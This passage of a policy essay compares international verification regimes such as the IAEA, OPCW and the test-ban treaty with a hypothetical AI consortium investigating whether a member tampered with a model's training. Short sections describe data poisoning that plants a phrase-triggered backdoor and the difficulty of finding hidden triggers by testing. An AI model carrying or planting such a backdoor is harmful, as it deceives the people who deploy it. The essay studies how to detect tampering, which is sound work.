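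The negotiating states wanted some protection in return, so the Board must take account of the assurance inspections have already provided and give the state every reasonable opportunity to reassure it. The drafters meant this to keep trivial matters from becoming international incidents, but a state that wastes the opportunity strengthens the case against it.

Carlson writes that if inspectors discover material that a state should have declared, they begin by presuming that the omission may be part of a plan to divert the material. The state must then satisfy the Agency that it is not. This goes further than a burden of production, because a state that hands over all its records may still lose if they leave the Board in doubt.

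It is less clear how much doubt is enough to support a finding. Carlson thinks the Board can't treat ignorance as proof, and that it can find diversion only if diversion is more likely than not. But blocking inspectors is itself a serious breach, so the Board need not decide what the state was hiding. The hardest case is a state that cooperates but whose records are too poor to show whether diversion occurred. The model agreement sets no figure for how much doubt is enough in that case.

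### From an anomaly to the Security Council

The Agency's procedure has five steps, and each has a fairly close counterpart in the running case.

| Step | Nuclear safeguards | Running case |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anomaly | Inspectors find something that could indicate diversion | The score on A's grid falls from 88 to 62 percent during B's stage |
| Explanation | The state may explain it | B says the model forgot what it had learned |
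| Special inspection | The Agency seeks information or access beyond its routine visits | Engineers ask for B's raw logs and daily checkpoints |
| Board decision | The Board decides whether it has enough assurance | The members decide whether to certify B's stage |
| Report | The Board informs all members, the Security Council and the General Assembly | The laboratory tells everyone who uses the model |

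Small inconsistencies rarely get past the second step. *IAEA Mechanisms to Ensure Compliance with NPT Safeguards* (2020), written for the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR) by Olli Heinonen, a former head of the Agency's inspectors, distinguishes discrepancies from anomalies. A difference between a plant's records and what an inspector saw is a discrepancy. If it involves enough material for a bomb, it becomes a possible anomaly and is reported to the Director General. A refusal to admit inspectors is also an anomaly. In either case, the state first gets a chance to explain.

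If the explanation is inadequate, the Agency can request a special inspection. A state that disagrees may ask for arbitration, but under paragraph 18 the Board can still demand "essential and urgent" action while the dispute is pending. The model agreement also excludes findings under paragraph 19, which may be the most damaging to a state, from arbitration by an outside tribunal.

The last step, reporting, is disputed. The Agency's Statute requires the Board to report any non-compliance it finds, but paragraph 19 says the Board "may" report. UNIDIR concludes that the Board can choose whether to report. Carlson thinks the drafters used "may" only to confirm that the Board has the power to report when it cannot prove diversion, and that the Board must report once it finds non-compliance. The disagreement had practical consequences for Iran, which the Board did not report until 15 months after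 its finding. A consortium should set a deadline for reporting.

### How the Board has decided

North Korea is the clearest example of a finding based on missing assurance. It told the Agency in 1992 that it had separated a small amount of plutonium on one occasion. Laboratory analysis of the inspectors' samples suggested it had done so several times. The Agency asked to see two sites that appeared to hold nuclear waste, which could have settled the matter, but North Korea said they were military sites unconnected with its nuclear programme.

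In February 1993 the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) requested a special inspection. North Korea refused, and in March it announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. On 1 April the IAEA Board of Governors found North Korea in non-compliance and reported that the agency could not verify that no nuclear material had been diverted. The Board made this finding without proof that North Korea was building a bomb. North Korea's 2006 nuclear test showed that the suspicion was sound and that the finding had not stopped it.

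The Syrian case is similar, but the finding rested on a positive conclusion about what Syria had built. Israel bombed a building in the Syrian desert in September 2007, and Syria cleared the site. Inspectors visited in June 2008 and found particles of processed uranium. Syria suggested that these came from Israeli missiles and refused further visits. The Agency never requested a special inspection. Its Director General reported in May 2011 that the building was "very likely" a nuclear reactor, and the Board found that Syria had breached its agreement by failing to declare it.

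That resolution passed by 17 votes to 6, with 11 abstentions, so fewer than half of the Board's 35 members supported it. Under a similar rule, three members of a seven-state consortium could condemn a fourth if the other three abstained. The members should decide in advance whether an abstention counts as a vote against.

The Board treated South Korea and Egypt more leniently. South Korean scientists had enriched a fraction of a gram of uranium in 2000 and separated less than a gram of plutonium in the early 1980s, without declaring either. Egypt had failed to declare nuclear material and experiments. Carlson says the Board considered both breaches very serious but did not find non-compliance. He attributes the failures to poor training, weak regulators and a poor safeguards culture. Both states answered the inspectors' questions, and the Board could be satisfied that there had been no diversion.

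Critics suspect that having friends on the Board also helped. This is hard to test because the Board has never published criteria for deciding which failures count as non-compliance. The pattern looks odder because the Board reported Romania to the Security Council in 1992 over about 100 milligrams of plutonium, less than South Korea had separated, even though Romania's new government had itself exposed the old regime's actions.

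The South Korean result is still a useful precedent for B. If a technician loaded an unapproved file out of carelessness, B can admit it, show the members the file, and let them repeat the day's training. The members could then close the matter without a finding against B, since a host will not admit a mistake if it expects the same penalty as for sabotage.

### Iran before and after the attacks

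On 12 June 2025, the Board found Iran in non-compliance by 19 votes to 3, with 11 abstentions. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) quotes two findings from the resolution. The first was that Iran had failed since 2019 to cooperate fully over undeclared material and activities at several sites. The second, under Iran's version of paragraph 19, was that the Agency could not verify that there had been no diversion. Inspectors had found traces of uranium at undeclared sites and spent years asking Iran to explain them, according to Al-Monitor (2026).

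Israel attacked Iran's nuclear sites the next day, and the United States joined on 22 June. A few days after the first strikes, the Agency's Director General, Rafael Grossi, said on CNN that his inspectors had no proof of a systematic effort to build a nuclear weapon. This fit the Board's resolution, which had found only that Iran had not cooperated and that the Agency lacked assurance. But people who heard "non-compliance" on the eve of a war may well have taken it to mean that Iran was building a bomb.

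Iran says the Agency let itself be used. According to Tehran Times' *IAEA board passes anti-Iran resolution despite objections*, Foreign Minister Abbas Araghchi wrote to Board members that the attacks came less than 24 hours after the resolution, and asked whether the Agency was again providing political cover. The sequence doesn't prove that the vote caused the attack, which Israel had been preparing for months. Grossi told the Board on the first day of the strikes that nobody should ever attack nuclear facilities. Iran's mission in Vienna complains that he has not condemned the attacks as aggression, according to Iranian news agency YJC's *نمایندگی دائم ایران نزد سازمان ملل متحد در وین تأکید کرد* (2026).

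The attacks also prevented the Agency from regaining the assurance it lacked. Its inspectors left Iran, which then passed a law suspending cooperation. A new inspection agreement, signed in Cairo in September 2025, collapsed within three months. The United States and Israel attacked again on 28 February 2026. As of June, inspectors had been able to visit only one declared facility in the latest reporting period, the Bushehr power plant. They could not say what had happened to 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to as much as 60 percent, which needs little further enrichment to reach weapons grade.

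The Board waited until 9 September 2026 to send the case to the Security Council. It voted 23 to 3, with 8 abstentions, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026). The Association thinks the Council is unlikely to act because Russia and China can veto any measure. In a statement to the Board published by the UK government (2026), the resolution's sponsors said the Board had a legal duty to report Iran and had put it off to give Iran time.

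The dispute was no closer to a solution in November. Grossi reported that the Agency could not rule out diversion of declared material, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reports that Western governments accused Iran of "stonewalling" at that month's Board meeting. Iran's envoy replied that blaming Iran for the loss of monitoring reversed cause and effect, according to *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026) by PressTV, the Iranian state broadcaster. Iran also fears that information it gives the Agency will reach the United States, which sits on the Board, and help it choose targets.

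The Agency lacks assurance, whoever is to blame, and Grossi would mislead the world if he said otherwise. But it is unfair to punish a state for gaps in the evidence that its accusers helped create. Iran's responsibility is still hard to dismiss entirely, because it has also kept inspectors away from sites that nobody bombed.

A consortium could face the same problem on a smaller scale. Suppose hackers working for A break into B's centre and damage the log server while looking for proof of tampering. The members can no longer certify B's stage, and they should say so. They should also make A pay for the stage to be repeated.

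### Evidence from intelligence services

Inspectors rarely discover secret sites by themselves. UNIDIR notes that finding them usually takes intelligence capabilities, which the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) does not have, so it depends partly on what states choose to share. American satellite photographs shown to the IAEA's Board in February 1993 helped persuade members that North Korea was hiding something. But the states with the best intelligence often have a strong interest in the outcome.

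Some of the information that states give inspectors is false. In early 2003 the United States gave the International Atomic Energy Agency letters that seemed to show Iraq buying uranium from Niger. Inspectors soon found that the letters were forged, partly because one bore the name of a minister who had left office years earlier. The Agency's Director General, Mohamed ElBaradei, reported this to the Security Council on 7 March, less than two weeks before the invasion.

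Iran has contested such material for two decades. In 2005 the Agency received documents, said to come from an Iranian laptop, that described work on a missile warhead and on high explosives. Iran called them fabrications and objected that it could not examine the originals. ElBaradei himself complained in his reports that the states supplying the documents would not let him share enough of them with Iran for a proper discussion. His complaint was reasonable, because an accused state can hardly show that a document is forged if it has seen only a summary.

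In 2011 the Agency judged the information credible overall, saying that more than ten states had supplied material and that it was consistent with what its own inspectors had learned. Using material from many states is better than relying on one government, though ten intelligence services can repeat the same source. In 2015 the Agency concluded that Iran had run a coordinated weapons effort before the end of 2003, and said it had no credible signs of such work after 2009.

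A later episode suggests that this kind of evidence is better used to direct inspections. Israeli agents stole an archive of nuclear documents from a Tehran warehouse in 2018, and Israel publicly named another site in the city. Inspectors sampled that site in 2019 and found uranium particles. Iran could dismiss the Israeli documents as propaganda, but it had to explain the particles because the Agency had collected and analysed them itself.

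Suppose A's intelligence service says it has intercepted a message ordering the change on the eleventh day, and A will show the panel only a translation. The panel could use the translation to decide which day's training to repeat and which account's logins to examine. It should not count the translation towards a finding against B unless B has seen enough of the message to answer it. A may reasonably refuse to reveal how it intercepted the message, but the panel should then treat the message only as a tip.

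### How much has to be missing

Nuclear inspectors use the Agency's "significant quantity" to judge roughly how much missing material should worry them. It is the approximate amount from which someone might be able to make a bomb, allowing for losses in production: 8 kilograms of plutonium, or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. The uranium that inspectors cannot find in Iran amounts to about ten significant quantities.

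The Agency has also traditionally aimed for its tests to have a 90 percent chance of detecting the loss of one significant quantity of the most sensitive material, with a false alarm rate of 5 percent or less. These targets determine how much work the inspectors must do.

Suppose a store holds 200 sealed containers, each with 2 kilograms of plutonium. A thief needs to empty four of them to get 8 kilograms. If inspectors open containers at random, they must open 87 to have a 90 percent chance of finding at least one of the four. If they open only 20, the chance is about 35 percent.

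Counting is harder in a plant that dissolves and processes its material. If 8 tonnes of plutonium pass through in a year and the measurements are accurate to 1 percent, the uncertainty is 80 kilograms, or ten significant quantities. Inspectors therefore also use cameras and seals. They still know what they are trying to count, and any 8 kilograms of plutonium is about as dangerous as any other.

A consortium could set similar goals for behavioural tests. Suppose the members test thirty subjects before and after each stage, with 400 questions on each, and consider a true fall of 10 percentage points on any subject large enough to matter. They ask the host for an explanation whenever a model that began at about 88 percent on a subject gets at least 28 fewer questions right. If the model's real ability had not changed, chance alone would trigger a request in about 4 percent of stages. The members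 would detect a true fall of 10 points nearly 90 percent of the time. In the running case, the model got 104 fewer questions right, so B would have to explain the fall.

This threshold would filter out random variation but measures danger poorly. A 10-point drop on poetry would hardly matter. One wrong answer about which breaker to open during a fault could black out a city, yet it would lower A's score by only a quarter of a point.

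Measuring the amount of altered data would not solve the problem either. In 2025, researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute found that about 250 planted documents could make a model produce nonsense whenever its prompt contained a particular phrase, whether the model had 600 million or 13 billion weights. In B's collection of 50,000 files, 250 would be 0.5 percent. Researchers have yet to show how far the result applies to subtler changes or larger models, but it is a good reason not to ignore a small share of unapproved files.

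The members could instead use two thresholds. They would ask about any file that does not match its approved fingerprint, however small the difference, because computers can easily check all 50,000. They would ask about test scores only when scores drop by more than an agreed amount, which would be smaller for subjects such as grid safety. Crossing either threshold would lead only to a question, as a discrepancy does in nuclear safeguards.

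### Proving that a model hides nothing

B can show that its files match the approved ones, but A may then ask it to prove that the model contains no hidden behaviour. *Verification for International AI Governance* (a report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, published by Oxford University's AI governance programme) calls this an asymmetric burden of proof. A state can prove that it has an AI capability by demonstrating it, but showing that it lacks one may take a large amount of varied evidence, which still can't rule out a secret team or an undeclared site.

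A model has too many possible inputs to test them all. Suppose a saboteur has trained the model to give bad advice only when a request contains a certain sequence of five words, chosen from a vocabulary of 10,000. There are 10,000⁵, or 100 billion billion, possible sequences. Testers who tried a billion of them would have one chance in 100 billion of hitting the right one. They can use cleverer methods to search for likely triggers or suspicious patterns in the weights, but no method can yet guarantee that they have found everything.

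The main difference from nuclear safeguards is that no amount of testing can make a consortium almost certain about a model's behaviour. The inspectors in the plutonium store could open all 200 containers and be almost certain that nothing was missing. If a finding of "not able to verify" covered hidden behaviour, the members could make it about every model they trained, and they would probably make it only against hosts they disliked.

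Harack and colleagues describe three ways inspectors handle negative claims. Inspectors start with a state's declarations, because these are limited in number and specific. They look separately for things the state left out. They also track resources that exist in known amounts, such as computing power, because the more of these a state can account for, the less remains for secret work.

The first method suits a consortium well because the members have already agreed on the files, code and settings for B's stage. They could apply the second by comparing B's logs with evidence that B's centre did not produce, such as electricity bills or the laboratory's copies of the daily fingerprints.

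The third method is less useful against tampering than against a secret training project. Suppose B used 1,000 processors for 30 days, or 720,000 processor-hours, and can account for 99 percent of them. The missing 7,200 hours are far too few to train a large model from scratch. But if 200 hours of extra training are enough to spoil the answers about A's grid, B could have done it 36 times. To rule out one such run, B would have to account for about 99.97 percent of its hours. A saboteur who swapped files within the approved run would need no extra hours at all.

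The consortium should therefore certify how B carried out the work, rather than the absence of hidden behaviour. It can check that B used the approved files and settings, that someone else can repeat randomly chosen days of training and get the recorded result, and that no unexplained fall in the scores exceeds the agreed limit. B can meet these conditions if it kept good records. The certificate would not guarantee that the model is safe, so the members should keep testing it in use.

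### "B tampered" and "the consortium cannot certify B's stage"

The two findings differ in almost every practical respect.

| | "B tampered" | "The consortium cannot certify B's stage" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What the members need | Proof of a deliberate change for which B is responsible | Serious doubt about how B carried out the stage |
| Threshold | 90 percent | More than a 5 percent chance of tampering |
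| If the evidence is evenly balanced | A loses | The stage goes uncertified |
| Consequence | The members suspend or expel B | The members repeat the stage |
| How B can respond | It rebuts A's evidence | It produces records or helps with a repeat |

Suppose the members estimate a 15 percent chance of tampering after one alarm. If B sends only summaries, as an innocent host might also do, their estimate might rise to about 21 percent. That is far too low for a finding against B, but about four times the earlier 5 percent threshold for repeating the stage.

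Now suppose B hands over everything. All the files match, and the repeated days of training reproduce its checkpoints. If this result is 20 times as likely after an honest stage as after a tampered one, the chance of tampering falls from 15 percent to less than 1 percent. The members can certify the stage, and B has cleared itself without proving that the model hides nothing. The model still does badly on A's grid, but A now has good reason to look for the fault in the approved data.

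The weaker finding could still hurt B. Newspapers might report "the consortium cannot certify B's stage" as "B suspected of sabotage", and customers might avoid B's computing centre. Iran's experience suggests that careful wording gives limited protection when other governments are looking for a reason to act. The treaty should say that a refusal to certify is not evidence of tampering, and that no member may use it to justify sanctions. B should also be able to challenge a refusal before outside experts, a right that the nuclear agreement denies states.

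The best protection is to make certification routine. Nuclear inspectors visit Japan and Canada as well as states under suspicion, so a visit by itself does not imply an accusation. If every stage must be certified before the next begins, C and D must produce their records on the same terms as B, and A can have B's logs checked without accusing anyone. In the running case, the members would have asked for those logs on the day B's stage ended, before A had tested any questions about its grid.

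## What it takes to open an investigation

In the running case, the seven members had not made certification routine, so A has to ask for an investigation, and somebody has to decide whether a fall from 88 to 62 percent justifies one. Demanding proof of tampering at this point would make no sense, because the investigation is meant to look for it. But if any suspicion were enough, a member could search a rival's computers whenever it liked.

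Existing treaties differ most in whether an investigation goes ahead when the other members do nothing.

### Inspections that go ahead unless members stop them

The Chemical Weapons Convention has the more permissive rule. Any member can demand an inspection of any site in another member's territory, which the treaty calls a challenge inspection. The request goes to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). Its 41-member Executive Council has 12 hours to cancel the inspection, according to the treaty text in the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Article IX Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding*. To cancel it, three-quarters of all Council members must consider the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the treaty.

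The treaty's annex, *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX*, lists what a request must contain. The accuser must name the state, describe the site, identify the rule the state may have broken, and supply the information behind its concern. The annex does not specify how strong that information must be.

The inspected state learns the exact location at least 12 hours before the inspectors land, and must let them into the site within 108 hours of their arrival. While the two sides negotiate access, the state has to record every vehicle that leaves, so it can't easily truck the evidence away. At a computing centre, recording vehicles would not stop a technician from deleting a month of logs in seconds. A consortium could require B to send the other members a digital fingerprint of every log and checkpoint within a few hours of a request. The fingerprints would reveal nothing about the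 defence ministry's work, but B could no longer swap a file without someone noticing. They would not expose changes B made before the request.

A member can also start by asking the other state for clarification, which that state must provide within ten days. The treaty encourages this step but does not require it.

### Inspections that need approval

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty sets a higher threshold for opening an inspection. States adopted it in 1996, but several countries whose ratification it requires, including the United States and China, have not ratified it. The treaty has therefore not entered into force, so nobody has used its detailed inspection rules.

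The *1996 Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (Centre for International Law, 1996) requires a request for an inspection to be based on data from the treaty's own monitoring stations, technical information that a state has lawfully gathered itself, or both. A defector's story would not be enough. At least 30 of the Executive Council's 51 members must then vote for the inspection within 96 hours.

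*Article IV*, an American government commentary kept by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), describes the 30-vote rule as a compromise. Some negotiators wanted a "red-light" system, in which inspections proceed unless the Council stops them, and others wanted a "green-light" system, in which inspections need the Council's approval, perhaps by a two-thirds vote. Negotiators also disagreed about evidence. Some states objected to requests based on national data because these would favour countries with the best satellites, but the United States insisted on allowing them. A's 400 questions are national data in this sense, and a consortium should allow them too, provided the laboratory can repeat the test.

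The accused state has 72 hours to explain itself while the Council considers the request. The Council does not wait for a formal report on the explanation, as some negotiators had wanted, because certain traces of a nuclear explosion fade quickly. The overlap also gives the accused state a reason to answer promptly, since the Council may approve an inspection before receiving an answer that would have prevented it. Inspectors must arrive within six days of the request.

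The rules for what happens after approval are more useful to a consortium than the 30-vote rule. The inspectors begin with the least intrusive methods where they can and report within 25 days. They then continue unless a majority of the whole Council votes to stop them. They need a majority vote in favour to drill for radioactive samples or to stay beyond 60 days, so the members can see what the earlier work found before deciding on either.

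### Trade panels and the Security Council

A complainant at the WTO needs no evidence to get a hearing. The *Understanding on Rules and Procedures Governing the Settlement of Disputes* requires it first to ask the other member for consultations. If these don't settle the matter within 60 days, the complainant can request a panel by identifying the measure it objects to and briefly stating the legal basis. The WTO must set up the panel no later than the second meeting that has the request on its agenda, unless the members decide by consensus not to. Any one objection, including the complainant's own, prevents that consensus, so the complainant can always get its panel.

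This is sensible for trade, where the measure is often a published law and the panel does not have to search anyone's premises. It is less suitable for a search of B's computers, and it is slow. E's final tuning takes 20 days, so if E started on schedule, it would finish 40 days before A could request a panel. The WTO's shorter period for urgent cases is also 20 days.

An investigation is hardest to open under the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which has no inspectors. A member with a complaint can call a consultative meeting of all members, but the meeting works by consensus, so the accused member can block any conclusion. The complaining member can also complain to the United Nations Security Council and should include all the evidence it has. The Council can order an investigation if nine of its fifteen members vote in favour and none of the five permanent members votes against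 it.

### The same rules with seven members

Copying one of these fractions can produce odd results in a small consortium. In a consortium of seven, the chemical rule would require six votes to stop an inspection of B, because three-quarters of seven is 5.25. The treaty also excludes the accuser and the accused from the decision, which leaves only five voters. The members could therefore never stop an inspection, even one that A had requested out of spite.

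Thirty of 51 votes is about 59 percent, which means five votes out of seven. The test-ban treaty says that the accuser and the accused take part in the discussion "without voting", though FAS's commentary discusses this clause only for states that are not on the Council. If A and B couldn't vote, all five other members would have to approve the inspection, and B would need one ally to block it. If they could vote, A would need four supporters, and B would need two allies to block it.

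| Rule | Votes among seven members | Who could block an inquiry into B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chemical weapons | Six to stop it, but only five may vote | Nobody |
| Nuclear tests | Five to approve it, and only five may vote | Any one of the other five members |
| Biological weapons (Security Council) | Five to approve it, with no veto | B and two allies, or one member with a veto |
| WTO panel | All seven must agree to stop it | Nobody, since A would object |

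The members can correct the first two rows by counting only those entitled to vote. Three-quarters of five is 3.75, so four of the five could stop an inspection, and A would need the support of two to keep the inspection going. If an inspection needed a simple majority of the five to proceed, A would need the support of three.

Whether votes are needed to stop an inspection or to approve it may matter more than the exact number required, because states outside a dispute often prefer to abstain. If F and G buy electricity from B and machines from A, they may not want to vote against either. Their abstentions would help A if the inspection goes ahead by default, and B if it needs approval.

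### The inspection right that nobody has used

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a member can request a challenge inspection without allies and with hardly any evidence, but these permissive rules have not made such inspections common. The *Chemical Weapons Convention Bulletin*, an undated guide for American companies from the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, says that there had been none anywhere in the world when it was written, and no state seems to have requested one since.

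Syria would have been the obvious case. It joined the Convention in 2013, weeks after a nerve gas attack near Damascus, but chemical attacks continued. In April 2018, a week after an attack on the town of Douma, the United States, Britain and France bombed three Syrian sites. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019), an American law journal article, argues that the three countries should have requested an inspection instead. OPCW inspectors had visited one of the sites, the Barzah research centre, twice in 2017 under a separate decision and had reported no breach there.

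The allies never fully explained why they did not use the procedure, but several reasons are likely. The OPCW already had a fact-finding mission and a team checking Syria's declarations, and both could work without a formal charge. The most urgent question was who had used chemicals in towns under attack, and inspecting a laboratory might not have answered it. Inspectors were also in danger, and gunmen had attacked one of their convoys in 2014. Perhaps most important, Syria would have had notice and some days to clean up. If the inspectors had then found nothing, Syria could have cited their report for years.

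The gentler methods missed a lot. After President Assad's government fell in December 2024, the OPCW said there might be more than 100 sites linked to chemical weapons in Syria, several times the number he had declared. Challenge inspections might not have found them either, because a member has to know where to send the inspectors.

Members of a consortium may not request an investigation even when the treaty makes it easy to open one. A request is a public accusation by one government against another, and the accuser risks its reputation if the investigators find nothing. It may also fear that the accused will demand an inspection of the accuser's own centre in return. A government that saw a 15 percent chance of tampering would probably hesitate, even if the treaty required no vote. The International Atomic Energy Agency's special inspections avoid part of this problem because the agency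 requests them, rather than a rival state.

### Charges over insects and laboratories

States have accused one another under the Biological Weapons Convention, and the procedure has failed to settle the charges. In April 1997 Cuba accused the United States of dropping a crop-eating insect, *Thrips palmi*, on the island from an aircraft. Zanders (2022) writes in *Treaties are like Roses* that Cuba had noticed the infestation about five months earlier and linked it to an authorised American flight over its territory. American officials replied that the plane had no spraying equipment and carried extra fuel in its pesticide tanks for a long journey (Los Angeles Times, 1997). An entomologist told the newspaper that the insect was already widespread in the Caribbean.

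The consultative meeting took place in Geneva that August. *Cuba BW allegations*, a newsletter report from the time, says that 75 member states attended. According to a news report kept by FAS, the British chairman, Ian Soutar, told reporters that the flight had taken place and part of Cuba had an infestation, but that the meeting could not establish a causal link between them. The delegates saw no need for a field investigation and asked diplomats from six countries to clarify what had happened. The diplomats did not reach a definite conclusion either.

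A's complaint is similar. Everyone agrees that B hosted the stage and that the score fell, but nobody can yet say whether B caused the fall. The seven members can still find out, because B holds 30 daily checkpoints. By contrast, the delegates in Geneva met ten months after the flight, when a field team could have learned little from the insects about how they had arrived.

Outsiders also had little information with which to judge the Cuban case. Think Global Health reports that governments published the consultation's procedural report but not the substantive one, and that the statements and rebuttals are not available. A consortium has good reasons to keep B's logs confidential, but it should at least tell its members what the investigators examined and concluded.

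Russia made the second charge in 2022, after invading Ukraine, when it claimed that laboratories there were doing military biological work with American money. According to Zanders (2023), in *The Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention Confronting False Allegations and Disinformation*, Russia relied on documents it said it had recovered from captured laboratories, and the charge escalated an older campaign of disinformation. Russia requested a consultative meeting on 29 June. The BWC Formal Consultative Meeting's *Final report* (2022) records eight sessions between 26 August and 9 September. According to a United Nations summary of a later briefing on the charge, the sessions ended with a report that the members had reached no consensus.

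In October Russia complained to the Security Council and proposed a commission of inquiry. Lentzos's *Biological weapon allegations* calls the request unprecedented and says that Council members did not find the evidence convincing. Only Russia and China voted for the proposal. The United States, Britain and France voted against it, and the other ten members abstained. The proposal received only two of the nine votes it needed, so it would have failed even without the three vetoes.

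The vote was probably right on the merits. UN officials had told the Council that they knew of no biological weapons programme in Ukraine, and the proposed commission would have consisted of the Council's own members, including Russia. But the officials also said that the UN had neither the mandate nor the capacity to investigate. If a neutral laboratory could have visited quickly, Ukraine might have had a report to show anyone who believed the charge. An innocent host can benefit in the same way from an investigation that is easy to open, as long as the accuser does not choose the investigators.

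### The distillation dispute

The United States and China have no agreed procedure for their dispute over distillation, which means training one AI model on the outputs of another. In April 2026 the White House accused mostly China-based actors of "industrial-scale" copying of American models through proxy accounts, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). On 8 September, three US security agencies named DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot AI and three other Chinese companies. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* reports that their advisory lists the models each company targeted and describes how it disguised its requests.

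China's commerce ministry called the charges groundless the next day. It argued that distillation is a common and neutral technique that American companies use too, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026). The ministry threatened countermeasures but also offered talks. CNA's *Beijing says US firms train AI models on Chinese examples* reports that in July the ministry had already accused many American companies of distilling Chinese models.

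The US and Chinese governments disagree about what happened and about whether the alleged distillation would be wrong. National Herald's *US-China AI race heats up over alleged model 'distillation'* notes that distillation can violate a company's terms of service, but those terms are a contract with a customer and create no duty between states. A consortium has an advantage because its members can agree on a definition of tampering before anyone makes an allegation.

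The American and Chinese sides also have no neutral body that could compare their evidence. The American companies hold records of the questions and answers, while the Chinese companies hold their own training data. An examiner with access to both could look for the American answers in the Chinese data. Neither side's public statements include such a comparison, so outsiders have to decide which government to believe.

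The American agencies wrote that the copying happened "likely with Chinese government awareness", but even they did not say that China had ordered it. Under the usual rules of state responsibility, knowing what a private company is doing falls far short of directing or controlling it. The Next Web rightly warns against reading more into the agencies' phrase.

The advisory also suggests that AI companies subtly worsen their answers to suspected distillers without telling them. The Next Web points out that an ordinary customer wrongly suspected of distillation would then get worse answers and have no way to know. A consortium member with no forum for its complaint might likewise penalize B without an investigation, for example by quietly supplying it with poorer data.

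### A trigger in four stages

A consortium can vary the evidence it requires at each step of an investigation. Like the test-ban treaty, it can make the first steps easy to start because they use few resources and reveal little, and require more evidence before each intrusive step.

| Stage | What opens it | Who decides | What happens |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Automatic checks | The end of any training stage | Nobody | The laboratory compares fingerprints and tests thirty subjects |
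| Request for clarification | One mismatched file, or a fall in scores beyond the agreed limit | Nobody | B sends fingerprints of its records within hours and explains within ten days |
| Limited forensic look | An anomaly that B has not adequately explained | It proceeds unless four of the five uninvolved members stop it within 48 hours | The laboratory tests the daily checkpoints and repeats selected days of training |
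| Full inquiry | Evidence that the training departed from what the members approved | Three of the five uninvolved members approve it | Investigators examine raw logs and accounts, and interview staff |

Because the checks are automatic, no government has to make an accusation, which largely removes the problem that has kept states from using challenge inspections. A member could still ask for clarification based on its own test, but it should hand over the questions and results so that the laboratory can repeat the test.

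The limited look needs to go ahead by default. Otherwise B's friends might block it before anyone knew whether there was anything to find, and members who would rather not take sides could block it by abstaining. But a full inquiry exposes the host's staff and perhaps its secrets, so it is reasonable to make members approve it openly. By then they also have a technical result to justify their votes, so they would not have to rely on what they think of A and B.

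If a full inquiry is too easy to open, abuse by a hostile member is a greater danger than false alarms. Suppose a full inquiry costs an honest host €6 million in staff time and lost work. If 5 percent of sound stages set off a false alarm and each alarm led to a full inquiry, the expected cost would be €300,000 per stage, which is small beside the €10 million that an honest host gains in the earlier example. But if a rival could demand an inquiry after every stage, the host would lose €6 million each time and might stop hosting. The rival could also inspect the host's computers regularly. The chemical and test-ban treaties both let their councils act against members who abuse the right to request inspections, but it's better to stop abusive requests early.

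A bar that is too high leaves the damaged model in use and encourages members to act alone, as the three governments did over Syria and as the American advisory recommends for distillation. Also, if members investigate only when they are already fairly sure, an investigation will look like a verdict, and B will resist it harder.

### What A's first alarm justifies

After A's first alarm, the chance of tampering is about 15 percent. The number of correct answers fell by 104, well beyond the limit of 28, so under the graded rule the laboratory would send B a request for clarification.

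B's reply that the model forgot what it had learned is reasonable but incomplete without the daily checkpoints. The members can then certify the stage anyway, immediately repeat it elsewhere for €20 million, or open a limited inquiry.

Suppose the limited look costs €2 million and gives a clean result for 90 percent of honest stages and 10 percent of tampered ones. If the result is clean, the members will certify the stage. Otherwise, they will repeat it. As before, deploying a tampered model causes €380 million of damage.

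The chance of a bad result is 0.15 × 0.9 + 0.85 × 0.1, or 22 percent, so having to repeat the stage after one adds €4.4 million to the expected cost. There is also a 1.5 percent chance that someone tampered with the model and the look misses it, which adds another €5.7 million.

| Choice at a 15 percent chance of tampering | Expected cost |
| --- | --- |
| Certify the stage anyway | €57 million |
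| Repeat the stage at once | €20 million |
| Limited look first | €12.1 million |

The same calculation gives the range in which a limited look is worthwhile. If p is the chance of tampering, the expected cost of looking first, in millions of euros, is

2 + 20 × (0.1 + 0.8p) + 380 × 0.1p = 4 + 54p.

Certifying the stage without investigating has an expected cost of 380p, where p is the probability of tampering, and repeating the stage costs 20. Investigating first costs less than either option when p is between about 1.2 and 30 percent. Above 30 percent, the members should repeat the stage and use the forensic work only to find out who was responsible.

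The lower limit is only slightly above the 1 percent that the members might assume before any alarm. This suggests that their rules should allow a limited look on fairly weak evidence, and perhaps some random ones. But the figures are invented, and they leave out the harm to B from being exposed to a look. If the members valued that harm at another €3 million, the lower limit would rise to about 2.1 percent, still far below A's 15 percent.

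The laboratory should ask B for the 30 daily checkpoints and the files for the day the score fell, but not for the raw logs that show the defence ministry's work. If B refuses even this, the members can repeat B's stage instead of certifying it. If the score fell gradually and scores on other thinly covered subjects also fell, the chance of tampering drops to about 2 percent, and the members can close the matter.

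A bad result, such as an unapproved file on the eleventh day, would raise the probability of tampering to about 61 percent. That is too low to expel B, but it is a good reason for three members to approve a full inquiry into who loaded the file. E could start its final tuning while the laboratory works, with a 22 percent risk of having to discard the tuned model.

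## Neutral forensic panels

If the limited review turns up an unapproved file from the eleventh day and the members vote for a full inquiry, someone has to read the raw logs, question the staff and work out who loaded the file.

Ten of the joint laboratory's staff are among the forty people who could have tampered with the model, so the laboratory is not a neutral investigator, though it would otherwise be the obvious choice. The uninvolved members have interests too. C and D trained the model before B did and would rather the fault were not in their stages, E wants to start tuning, and F and G trade with both sides. The members therefore need outside investigators and a way of choosing them that neither A nor B can block.

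### Five admirals and a fishing fleet

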